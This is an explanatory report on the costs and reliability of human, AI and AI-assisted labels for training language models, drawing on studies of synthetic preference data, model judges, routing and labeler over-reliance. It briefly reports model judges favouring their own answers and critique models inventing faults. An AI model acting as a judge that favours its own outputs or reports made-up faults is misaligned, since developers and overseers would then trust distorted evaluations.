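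Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) had more success with a simple bet on yes-or-no questions, which in two experiments motivated people to obtain costly information and reveal what they had learned. To apply this to contract summaries, suppose reviewers have previously found a serious omission in 30% of them. A lawyer could read a new summary and bet on whether more or less than 30% of its other reviewers will report a serious omission. A lawyer who finds one should bet on more, but without reading the summary, the lawyer would have no basis for choosing.

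But the bet pays reviewers for predicting other people's answers. A specialist who notices an omission that most lawyers would overlook should expect the other reviewers to report nothing, and would earn more by betting on that. The scheme would discourage the specialist from reporting the errors that justify a higher rate. It could encourage honest effort on omissions that most competent reviewers would find, but a developer would still have to pay a specialist separately to look for the ones they would miss.

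### Splitting a budget between example answers and comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide which kind of feedback to buy. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, trained many models on five mixtures of example answers and comparisons, ranging from all comparisons to all example answers. The tasks covered mathematics, following instructions, summarization and general helpfulness.

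The exact split mattered little. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of splits reached at least 90% of the best score. Good splits for small models usually worked for larger ones too, so a developer can try all five splits on a small model and choose the middle of the range that works. When Wang and colleagues checked this procedure against larger models, it gave a score within 5% of the best in 94.3% of cases.

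They also varied the price of example answers from one to ten times the price of a comparison, mainly for mathematics. The range of good splits generally widened as example answers became more expensive.

These results cover models with up to 14 billion parameters and, in most tests, budgets of up to 15,000 examples. The training data also came from the same kind of task as the test, so the pattern may not hold when a model is trained on a broad mixture of data for unfamiliar work. Wang and colleagues left results below 5,000 examples out of the main analysis because they were too erratic. Many expert projects would fall below that threshold, since 5,000 comparisons at $375 each cost nearly $1.9 million. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that example answers contributed most when budgets were small.

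Another limitation is that these tests automatically scored summaries of Reddit posts by how many words they shared with a reference summary. Two splits could score equally well even if one produced a model that leaves out important clauses. A 10% tolerance is also generous for legal or medical work. If the best split gets 80% of cases right, one that gets 72% right still counts as nearly as good.

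For long texts, the cost of an example summary relative to a comparison depends on how many comparisons each reader makes per text. Wu and colleagues' labelers took about 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it. If a comparison takes half an hour after the reading and each reader makes only one, a summary costs 4% more than a comparison. If each reader makes 20, a summary costs about 12 times as much as a comparison, slightly above the highest ratio Wang and colleagues tested.

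## When can AI labels replace human ones, and at what saving?

An AI label is a judgment a model makes without a person looking at the item. AI labels have long been cheaper than human ones, and the gap has grown. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) estimated that comparing two summaries of a Reddit post would cost 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a person. The human price came from a Google Cloud service that charged by the word, and did not cover expert labelers. Lambert now estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to more than $10 and an AI one less than a cent.

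Cheap labels don't help a developer if they lead to a worse model, so it is more useful to compare models trained on the same budget.

### The same budget for both

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on either human comparisons from existing datasets or synthetic ones. They trained each model on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing Reddit posts.

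For the synthetic data, a small Llama-based model wrote a conversation or post and then two responses to it. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, voted 32 times on which response was better. Each synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, and the voting accounted for about 99% of the cost. The researchers priced a human example at $1.30. For $100, a developer could buy 76 human examples, about 9,800 synthetic ones for helpfulness, or about 5,200 for summarization.

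Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then trained on the comparisons. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's outputs with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which gpt-oss-20b preferred the trained model's output.

Models trained on synthetic data came close to their best win rates after a few hundred dollars of spending on helpfulness data, and mostly within the first $100 on summarization. Spending more added little and sometimes made the models worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget reached $1,000, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

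Human data helped little at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 examples, the best human dataset for helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never caught up. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Training on $300 of human data cut Qwen's win rate from 41% with no training to 20%, and Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover.

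Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human ones. On average, the mixtures did no better than the better source alone, and for Llama's summaries they did worse than either, at 52% to 56%. An experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found no benefit from combining the two. But synthetic examples are so cheap that they outnumbered human ones in every mixture Banerjee and colleagues tried, except on summarization when 99% of the money went to human examples. Banerjee and colleagues also chose the human examples without regard to whether the model would have got them wrong, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a few well-chosen human labels.

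### How far the result carries

The human and synthetic data also contained different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human judgment. In the human summarization data, from 2020, people chose between summaries written mostly by much weaker models, and training began by imitating the summaries they preferred. HelpSteer3, the human dataset that caught up on helpfulness, is from 2025. Another human dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, left all three models worse than they had been without training. Some of the advantage of synthetic data may therefore come from newer and more suitable text.

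The $1.30 per example covers only crowdworkers' pay and comes from a 2022 project in which they tried to get models to say harmful things. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 didn't change the conclusions, but experts cost far more. At $125 for one lawyer's judgment, the 10,000 examples would have cost $1.25 million instead of $13,000.

AI labels also cost more for longer texts, but their cost rises much more slowly than that of human labels. At the token prices that Banerjee and colleagues used, one vote on two summaries of a 30,000-word contract would cost a little over a cent, and 32 votes about 40 cents. Three lawyers cost $375, more than 900 times as much. Even at 20 times the price per token, the 32 votes would cost only about $8. Developers therefore have the most to save on long expert work, provided a model can judge it.

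The results can't show whether AI labels can replace human ones on long tasks, because the texts were short (the synthetic posts averaged about 400 tokens) and a model did the grading. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the grader's verdicts on each task. For summarization, they agreed with each other on only 60%, so their check is weak evidence that the grader was right.

Model judges tend to favor text that resembles their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that traces this preference to how familiar the text is, not only to whether the judge's own model family wrote it. So a grader from one company could still favor a model trained on another company's synthetic text. But bias alone would raise a win rate from 59% to 72%, as on Llama's summaries, only if the grader picked the model trained on synthetic data regardless of quality in about a third of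 comparisons. That would be a large bias, so bias probably explains only part of the gap.

The grader's instructions may also explain part of the success of models trained on synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues point out that these models wrote shorter outputs, so the usual bias toward long answers can't account for it. But under the instructions for summaries, the grader had to reject any that were repetitive or longer than the post before it considered what they covered. It also wasn't supposed to treat more true details as an improvement in themselves. These rules are sensible for a Reddit post, but a lawyer would want a contract summary judged on coverage first, because the serious mistake there is a missing clause.

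### Model judges against professionals

More direct evidence comes from studies in which models and professionals judged the same expert work. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants compared each of ten pairs of full research reports. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) collected results for complex medical reasoning, such as diagnosis.

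| Work judged | Measure | Model and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Research reports | Same verdict | 68% | 58% |
| Medical reasoning | Agreement score, range across studies | 0.47 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 |

On these measures, a good model judge agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. The judge's strength matters, since the correlation in *InsightPro* was 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra but 0.43 for a small Qwen model. The figure for research reports is based on ten pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

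Models may replace generalists sooner than experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two open models with crowdworkers and experts who had rated the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the models agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did. On fluency, neither the models nor the crowdworkers agreed with the experts.

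Other medical studies are less encouraging. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI systems' answers to questions that had come up in clinical practice, and leading models then made the same comparisons. The models mostly picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so much that its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the specialists' (average Kendall's tau of −0.20). Pooling several models' verdicts raised tau only to −0.07. A developer that used such a judge to choose between its own model and a competitor's could easily choose wrongly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this can happen even when a judge's overall agreement with people looks high.

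Model judges and experts can also notice different things. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked answers to Polish medical exam questions and agreed fairly well (0.65 after correcting for chance). Where they differed, the experts tended to focus on clinically relevant errors, while the model relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five model judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. A judge may be good at checking completeness but poor at checking whether a treatment is safe, and the paper recommends testing judges on each criterion separately.

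A model can match the agreement rate between experts and still be less useful than a group of them. If experts are each right on 80% of items and make their mistakes at random, two of them will agree on 68%. A model that is always right on 80% of the items and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because those contain an unusual clause, will also agree with an expert on 68%. The developer can cancel out the experts' mistakes by pooling labels from more of them, but more labels from the model will repeat the same mistakes.

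Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, whereas AI data has little noise but more bias. This fits the plateau in the equal-budget test. On average, 92% of Qwen-3-32B's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, so the labels were consistent, but more votes or examples could not correct the model's consistent errors.

### What a fair test would need

To test AI labels on contracts, a developer could have lawyers and a current model judge the same pairs of summaries, so that only the source of the verdicts differed. It would then train one copy of a language model on the lawyers' verdicts and another on the AI labels, and could train a third on as many AI labels as the lawyers' fees would buy. Different lawyers, with time to read the contracts and no knowledge of which copy wrote which summary, would compare the summaries the copies wrote. Some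 of the contracts should contain unusual clauses, because an overall preference for one copy could hide a difference in what the copies leave out.

The lawyers would cost $275,000 for 1,000 training pairs at $125 each and 400 final comparisons at $375 each. Including the third copy would add at least $150,000. Even then, 1,000 pairs might be too few, since the 769 human examples bought for $1,000 in the equal-budget test improved models little. The studies above measure only agreement, which is much cheaper but doesn't show what a model would learn from the labels.

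### Sending the doubtful items to people

Instead of choosing between human and AI labels for a whole project, a developer can pay people to judge only the items a model is likely to get wrong. This is called routing. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, tested a version with three steps:

1. A model labels every item.
2. A second model, or the same one again, reads each item with its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong.
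3. People review the items with the highest estimates until the budget runs out, and replace the labels that are wrong.

The developer has to decide how many items people should review. Lin and colleagues started from the model's error rate, which a developer can estimate from a small set of human labels. If the model gets 12% of items wrong, a checker that flagged every error and nothing else would send exactly 12% of items to people.

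Real checkers also flag correct labels, which uses up the budget and leaves some errors in place. The share of labels that remain wrong is

remaining errors = e − b · q

where e is the share the model got wrong, b is the share people review, and q is the share of reviewed labels that turn out to be wrong. One of the datasets had 940 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. GPT-4o answered about 283 of them wrongly, so people reviewed 283 items. When GPT-4o checked its own answers, 160 of the flagged labels were wrong and 123 were right. Another 123 wrong labels therefore stayed in the data, or 13% of the total. Reviewing items at random would have caught only 85 errors.

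The formula assumes that reviewers are always right, as Lin and colleagues did. If reviewers were right 85% of the time, they would add about 4.5 percentage points of error, for a total of nearly 18%.

To make up for the checker's misses, the researchers recommend adding a buffer to the review budget. With a 10% buffer, models trained on the partly reviewed data did almost as well as models trained entirely on human labels on four of six datasets, and the gap shrank considerably on the other two. But 29 labels in the radiology dataset would still be wrong even if the buffer covered a tenth of the whole dataset and every extra review found an error. Extra reviews also find progressively fewer errors, because the checker flags the obvious ones first.

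The saving depends almost entirely on the share of items that people review, so it is smallest on the tasks that are hardest for models. Lin and colleagues give the example of 50,000 images that would cost $4,000 to label by hand. With routing, the two model steps cost $200 and people review a tenth of the images for $400, which saves 85%. On their six datasets, the starting review budget ranged from 10% of items for car models to 34% for irony in tweets. If lawyers had to review 34% of contract comparisons, the average cost per comparison would fall from $375 to about $128.

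All six datasets contained images or short texts with a fixed set of possible labels. For longer summaries, Lin and colleagues suggest splitting the text into factual statements and sending only the doubtful ones to people. This could save a lot of time in checking for false claims, but it can't catch omissions.

Other methods choose what people see before any model has labeled it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on each mixture of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best prediction. Its developers tested the reward models but didn't use them to train language models. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) chooses which outputs people should compare using the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar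 records. On small budgets, this was more accurate than choosing pairs at random because people spent less time on comparisons with predictable results.

### A small human set that guides many AI labels

Human labels can also improve AI labels on items that no person sees. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to build reward models from 26 million comparisons.

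The team started with pairs of responses that people had judged carefully. They trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it against the human ones. Where it was wrong or unsure, they looked for similar pairs that nobody had checked and had several language models judge those, showing each model up to eight similar examples with human verdicts. After eight rounds, the process continued without people. The team trained another reward model on the human labels alone and used it to help decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

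People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or under 2%. The number may be much lower, since the team reports 2,000 to 3,000 human judgments a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. Each judgment took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents, so 100,000 would have cost $10,000 to $70,000. At the same prices, having people judge all 26 million pairs would have cost $2.6 million to $18.2 million.

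The small share of human labels made a large difference. In a test on the first round, filtering the new data with human labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with AI labels alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the AI labelers similar examples judged by humans raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI labeling.

However, the labelers could use search engines and consult leading models, so their judgments weren't purely human. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for people who followed the full procedure with these tools. The low score for AI labels alone may also be out of date, since the team couldn't afford to use the strongest models of the time on a large scale.

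The method would be harder to apply to expert work. Liu and colleagues suggest that about 100,000 carefully chosen human labels are enough. Those would cost $50,000 at the 50 cents per label they assume, but $12.5 million at $125 per label. They also prioritized pairs with a clear answer and discarded those their labelers couldn't decide. This probably made the data cleaner, but developers usually hire lawyers or doctors for help with pairs that are hard to decide.

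A developer that uses any of these methods still has to estimate how many errors remain in the items no person reviewed, which it can do by having experts check a random sample. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among the unreviewed items is probably below 1%. At $125 per item, that check costs $37,500, compared with about $4,000 for AI labels on 10,000 contract comparisons. One lawyer per item may not be enough, because a lawyer who is right 85% of the time would reject about 45 of 300 correct labels. Using three lawyers per item raises the cost of the check to $112,500.

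## Does AI help for labelers cut the cost or move the errors?

A developer that wants a person to judge every item can try to shorten the work by showing the labeler a model's output first. A lawyer comparing two contract summaries might see a suggested verdict, a list of criticisms of each summary, or a completed rubric to correct. This is called AI-assisted labeling, and unlike with AI labels, a person still makes the judgment. It saves money if checking an answer is quicker than working one out. But if the labeler accepts the model's mistakes, the developer pays almost as much as for a human label and gets the same errors an AI label would have.

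### How much time suggestions save

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) measured how much time AI help saves people labeling surveillance-style videos. Eighteen volunteers marked when each event began and ended, named it, and classed it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already proposed segments and labels. With the model's proposals, the average time per video fell from 190 seconds to 146, a saving of 23.1% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%).

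Savings on some short tasks are larger. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which presents a tool for labeling opinions in text, found in a small test that suggestions cut the time per example by 30%, from 34.8 seconds to 24.2. It also cites savings of 36% for X-ray images and 73% for identifying propaganda in tweets.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that a model's suggestions didn't save labelers time. They hired crowdworkers to assign themes to quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. On the New York quotes, people without suggestions took 54 seconds per quote, while people with them took 66 to 91 seconds. Some of the extra time went to rating how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups had to do.

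The type of work may explain the difference. Drawing segments on a video takes time, and a model can do much of it. Ticking a theme takes a moment, and most of the work is reading and deciding. Long expert judgments are more like labeling the quotes. The readers who judged summaries of novels spent about six hours reading each book, then 2.2 hours on each summary. Cutting the 2.2 hours by 23% would save half an hour, or 6% of the total for a reader who judged only one summary. A suggestion would save much more time if the labeler skipped the book, but then the labeler couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right.

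### More agreement between labelers

When volunteers in the video study had AI help, agreement between pairs of them rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Most of the change was in timing. The spread in the end times they gave for the same event fell by 42%, and the spread in start times by 27%. The variety of labels they chose barely changed, and they differed more in how many segments they marked.

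The volunteers left only 24% of the segments the model proposed unchanged and relabeled half. But nobody deleted a segment, so the model may still have influenced which parts of a video people paid attention to.

Gutiérrez and colleagues had no independent set of correct answers, so the extra agreement could mean that the model helped people find the right boundaries or that it led them all to the same wrong ones.

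### Who lets a wrong suggestion pass

To measure how often people catch mistakes, researchers need suggestions they know to be wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) wrote their own suggestions for *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure attributed to an AI, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

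| Error in the suggested figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

People were good at catching errors they could see in the table but poor at catching errors that required understanding the rules. They also rejected good suggestions when they didn't understand the rules. Only 21% correctly judged one accurate figure that took specialist knowledge to recognize as correct. A lawyer checking a suggested contract summary may likewise easily notice a wrong date but miss that a definition elsewhere in the contract changes the liability cap. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made without them.

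Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had been more skeptical of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct ones. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so skepticism may not be the cause. A vendor could ask about attitudes when it hires labelers, but applicants would soon learn which answers get them work.

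Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter a corrected figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A developer that asks lawyers to justify every disagreement with a model should expect fewer disagreements, including fewer valid ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

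Experience in the field doesn't stop people from missing an AI's errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos with 12 people who had taught. They scored 12 videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The teachers objected to 44% of these errors and to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 55% of the errors four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

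The AI's wrong scores did limited harm because the teachers had already recorded their own scores and seldom changed them. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was right. Making people judge first protects their independence, but it can't save time because they have to check the AI's score in addition to doing the original work.

### From random errors to shared ones

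Suppose a model suggests a verdict on each pair of contract summaries and is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that lawyers reject 44% of its wrong suggestions, as the teachers did, and accept all of its correct ones. The next table compares these lawyers with lawyers who work without help, are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes.

| | Without help | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
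| One lawyer is wrong | 15% | 5.6% |
| Majority of three lawyers is wrong | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Two lawyers agree | 74.5% | 95.1% |
| Two lawyers agree on the wrong verdict | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The suggestions are good value for a developer that can afford only one lawyer per item. One lawyer with the suggestions is slightly more accurate than three without them and costs $62.50 in pay instead of $187.50.

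Hiring more lawyers who see the model's suggestions does not reduce errors, because all their mistakes fall on the 10% of items where the model was wrong. If fewer than half of lawyers would catch an error, a majority vote makes it slightly more likely to go uncorrected. The developer also loses a useful warning. Two lawyers working without suggestions disagree on about a quarter of the items, which the developer can then send to a third, but with suggestions they disagree on only 5%. This looks like a large improvement in a quality report, even though both lawyers now endorse the wrong verdict on a larger share of items.

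The result depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the model were right only 70% of the time, a lawyer with help would be wrong on 16.8% of items, more than without help. The 44% catch rate may also be optimistic for legal work, where a strong model's remaining errors are probably subtle.

### When assisted labels become the test

Errors that people accept from a model do more damage in test data. In the worked case, the model is right on 90% of the items but would score 95.6% on a test built from one lawyer's assisted verdicts. The extra 5.6 points come from mistakes the lawyer approved. A perfect model would score only 94.4%, because the test would count its correct answers on those items as wrong, so a developer using this test would choose the flawed model.

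Schroeder and colleagues observed the same kind of inflation. Five people labeled each of 200 New York quotes, mostly about health and vaccination, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The researchers scored GPT-4 against these labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds labels that people didn't choose or misses ones they did.

| Who chose the labels used for scoring | GPT-4's score | Llama's score |
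|---|---|---|
| People without help | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

People had moved toward the suggestions, though neither model had changed. Without help, a majority of people chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When people could see the proposals, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

This also changed the community's apparent motives. Without help, people found only four quotes in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19.

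The people without help weren't necessarily right, since many of the themes were open to interpretation and workers often disagreed about them. The suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, and people who saw the suggestions did no worse on questions with a clear answer. But a developer can't use the higher score as evidence that the model is good, because the score would have gone up whether the suggestions were insightful or merely plausible. People with help also felt more confident in their answers in most of the comparisons, so asking labelers how sure they are wouldn't reveal the problem.

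The participants were crowdworkers, and experts may be more willing to contradict a model. A developer can avoid relying on that willingness by having people label its test data before seeing any suggestions, and by using assisted labels only for training.

### Whose labels count as correct?

To measure whether AI help improves accuracy, researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer. In a study of knee X-rays, that decision changed the result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high school students look for arthritis in 50 images, once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier and once without it, four weeks apart. Half of the students enrolled were assigned to use the AI first. In the AI session, students gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and then gave a final one.

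The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain, when measured against the labels in the public collection that supplied the images. The researchers also had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images independently and settle their disagreements. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images borderline. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. Answering "arthritis" for all 27 would have scored 77.8%.

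Some secondary tests found a small benefit when measured against the panel's grades. On the 27 clear images, seeing the classifier's answer led students to correct 61 wrong answers and abandon 40 right ones.

Most of the gain, measured against the public labels, came from the 23 borderline images. On these, students switched from the wrong answer to the right one 116 times and from right to wrong only 26 times. The classifier was trained on other images and labels from the same collection. The students therefore seem to have learned from it how doubtful cases are labeled in that collection, which is useful only if those labels are correct.

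The panel can't decide that either, because its members agreed on the exact grade only a little more often than chance before they discussed the images (0.18 after correcting for chance). Baltay and colleagues conclude that the AI's measured benefit depended on the choice of reference, and they don't claim the panel was right.

Suppose a developer tests AI help on contracts using reference verdicts from lawyers who had seen the model's suggestions. New lawyers who follow the model will then appear to become more accurate, even if their judgment has not improved.

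### What an extra error may cost

AI help pays for itself if the labor it saves is worth more than the errors it adds:

w · s > x · D

Here w is hourly pay, s is the time saved per label, x is the number of extra undetected errors per label, and D is the cost of one such error.

The 44 seconds saved per label in the video study are worth about $0.37 at $30 an hour. If AI help adds one undetected error in every 50 labels, the developer saves about $18 for each extra error, so the help saves money overall only if an error costs less than that. For a lawyer earning $125 an hour, saving 23.1% of the time on a half-hour judgment is worth about $14.40, and at the same error rate the break-even cost rises to roughly $720 per error. If the help removes more errors than it adds, as it did for a single lawyer in the worked case, it saves money however much an error costs.

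In training data, faster labeling may make up for a few extra random errors. Suppose AI help lowers a lawyer's accuracy from 85% to 83%. By the rule used earlier for noisy labels, each label loses about 11% of its training value. But if labels take 23% less time, the same money buys 30% more of them, and total training value rises by about 16%. This calculation fails if the errors come from the model's suggestions, because those errors repeat across labels.

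Time savings are also much easier to measure than extra errors. Gutiérrez and colleagues detected a 23% time saving in only 180 labeling sessions. A developer would need about 5,300 labels made with AI help and 5,300 made without it, all on items with known answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 15% to 17%. Paying for those labels at the lawyer's rate would cost about $580,000. A vendor that introduces suggestions will therefore notice the time savings within days, but it may never detect the extra errors.

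The developer can estimate the damage more cheaply by planting wrong suggestions, as Dong and colleagues did, and counting how many the labelers catch. With 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Multiplying the share of planted errors that labelers miss by the model's error rate gives the share of labels that suggestions are likely to spoil. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, since people in the emissions study caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another.

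### Critiques and evidence instead of verdicts

A model can also help labelers by pointing out possible faults. A lawyer may have to read a whole contract to find that a summary omits a clause, but if a model identifies the missing clause, the lawyer can check the claim in a minute or two.

OpenAI developed CriticGPT in 2024 to write critiques that help people find bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper adds that, according to CriticGPT's developers, more thorough critiques tend to include more invented faults.

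On the teaching videos, the AI judge found some real faults that people had missed. It flagged a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 teachers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The researchers found up to 16 cases in which the AI flagged something the group had overlooked, though some may have been matters of opinion.

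After the teachers saw the AI's output, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The answer key for this comparison came from a researcher who had seen the AI's comments. When the researchers built the key from the teachers' original scores instead, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some of the gain may have come from rescoring them.

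Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison of different kinds of help. Crowdworkers checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and some of them saw parts of a report from an AI fact-checker. The analysis focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure. The fact-checker got only 60.5% of these right, fewer than people did without help.

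The AI's help worked best when people saw only its search results and selected quotations, without its conclusion. They were right 73.3% of the time, significantly more often than people with no help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden conclusion was correct, and did not lower it when the conclusion was wrong.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. They were right about 86% of the time when the AI was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Overall, the help produced no measurable gain. Showing two reports that argued for opposite verdicts reduced this over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored much of the text.

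The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people with the evidence voted on the 280 doubtful sentences and the AI decided the rest. Some of that gain may come from practice rather than the evidence, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, people working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing labelers evidence no longer improved their work on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. A developer therefore can't assume that help that works for inexperienced labelers will also work for the experts it later hires.

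Other results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always correct, then tested simple ways of helping them judge its answers. None gave an overall advantage, though showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

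Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from an earlier experiment with more optimistic results. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. This advantage shrinks as models' general knowledge grows, though specialists may keep it longer.

There is little evidence on long expert documents. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people checked AI critiques of research papers instead of writing full reviews. All four found this easier, but their feedback included doubts about the critiques' reliability. Krishna and colleagues found that, with long summaries, pointing people to the right passage doesn't always help.

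A critique can also mislead by omitting faults. A lawyer who receives five valid criticisms of a summary may stop looking for a sixth, and a summary with no criticisms may seem safe to approve. A developer could test for this by deleting one valid criticism from some critiques and counting how many lawyers still find the fault.

### Labelers who use AI in secret

Some labelers use AI without authorization. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media on September 22 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing so. Cox spoke to three contractors, two of whom confirmed the dismissals, and obtained internal documents, one of which mentioned projects with more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity"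 of their work.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work submitted suspiciously fast. One internal document forbids them to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or to explain their suspicions to the labeler, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

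These signs are more useful for written answers than for comparisons. A reviewer can recognize the style of an explanation or an example answer, but a comparison may be a single click. A labeler who pastes two summaries into a chatbot and copies its choice leaves little trace except speed, and can hide that by waiting before submitting.

It is unclear how common this is. A contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 10%. Even an exact number of dismissals would leave out everyone who wasn't caught. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about crowdworkers' use of language models, including what signs they had noticed and how reliable their detection tools were. Their answers are based on suspicion, so they can't establish the true rate.

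A developer could get a better estimate by planting items on which the popular chatbots all give the same wrong answer, one that experts rarely give. If labelers choose that answer much more often than experts working under supervision, some of them are probably copying it. Chatbots improve quickly, so the developer would have to keep finding new items.

Secret AI use is especially damaging when a developer pays several people to judge the same item. If two of three lawyers copy the same chatbot's answer, that answer wins the vote. The developer has then paid $187.50 for three independent judgments and received one AI label that would have cost well under a dollar. The two lawyers' agreement also makes the label look more reliable than it is.

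Labelers can also give worthless judgments without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Planted items can catch this more easily than they can catch AI use, because a chatbot will get most ordinary planted items right.

A complete ban also has a drawback, since access to search engines and leading models made the human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* more useful. If a developer allows AI use, it can record what each labeler saw and have other people judge a sample of the same items without help. When labelers use AI despite a ban, the developer doesn't know which labels to compare with unaided ones.
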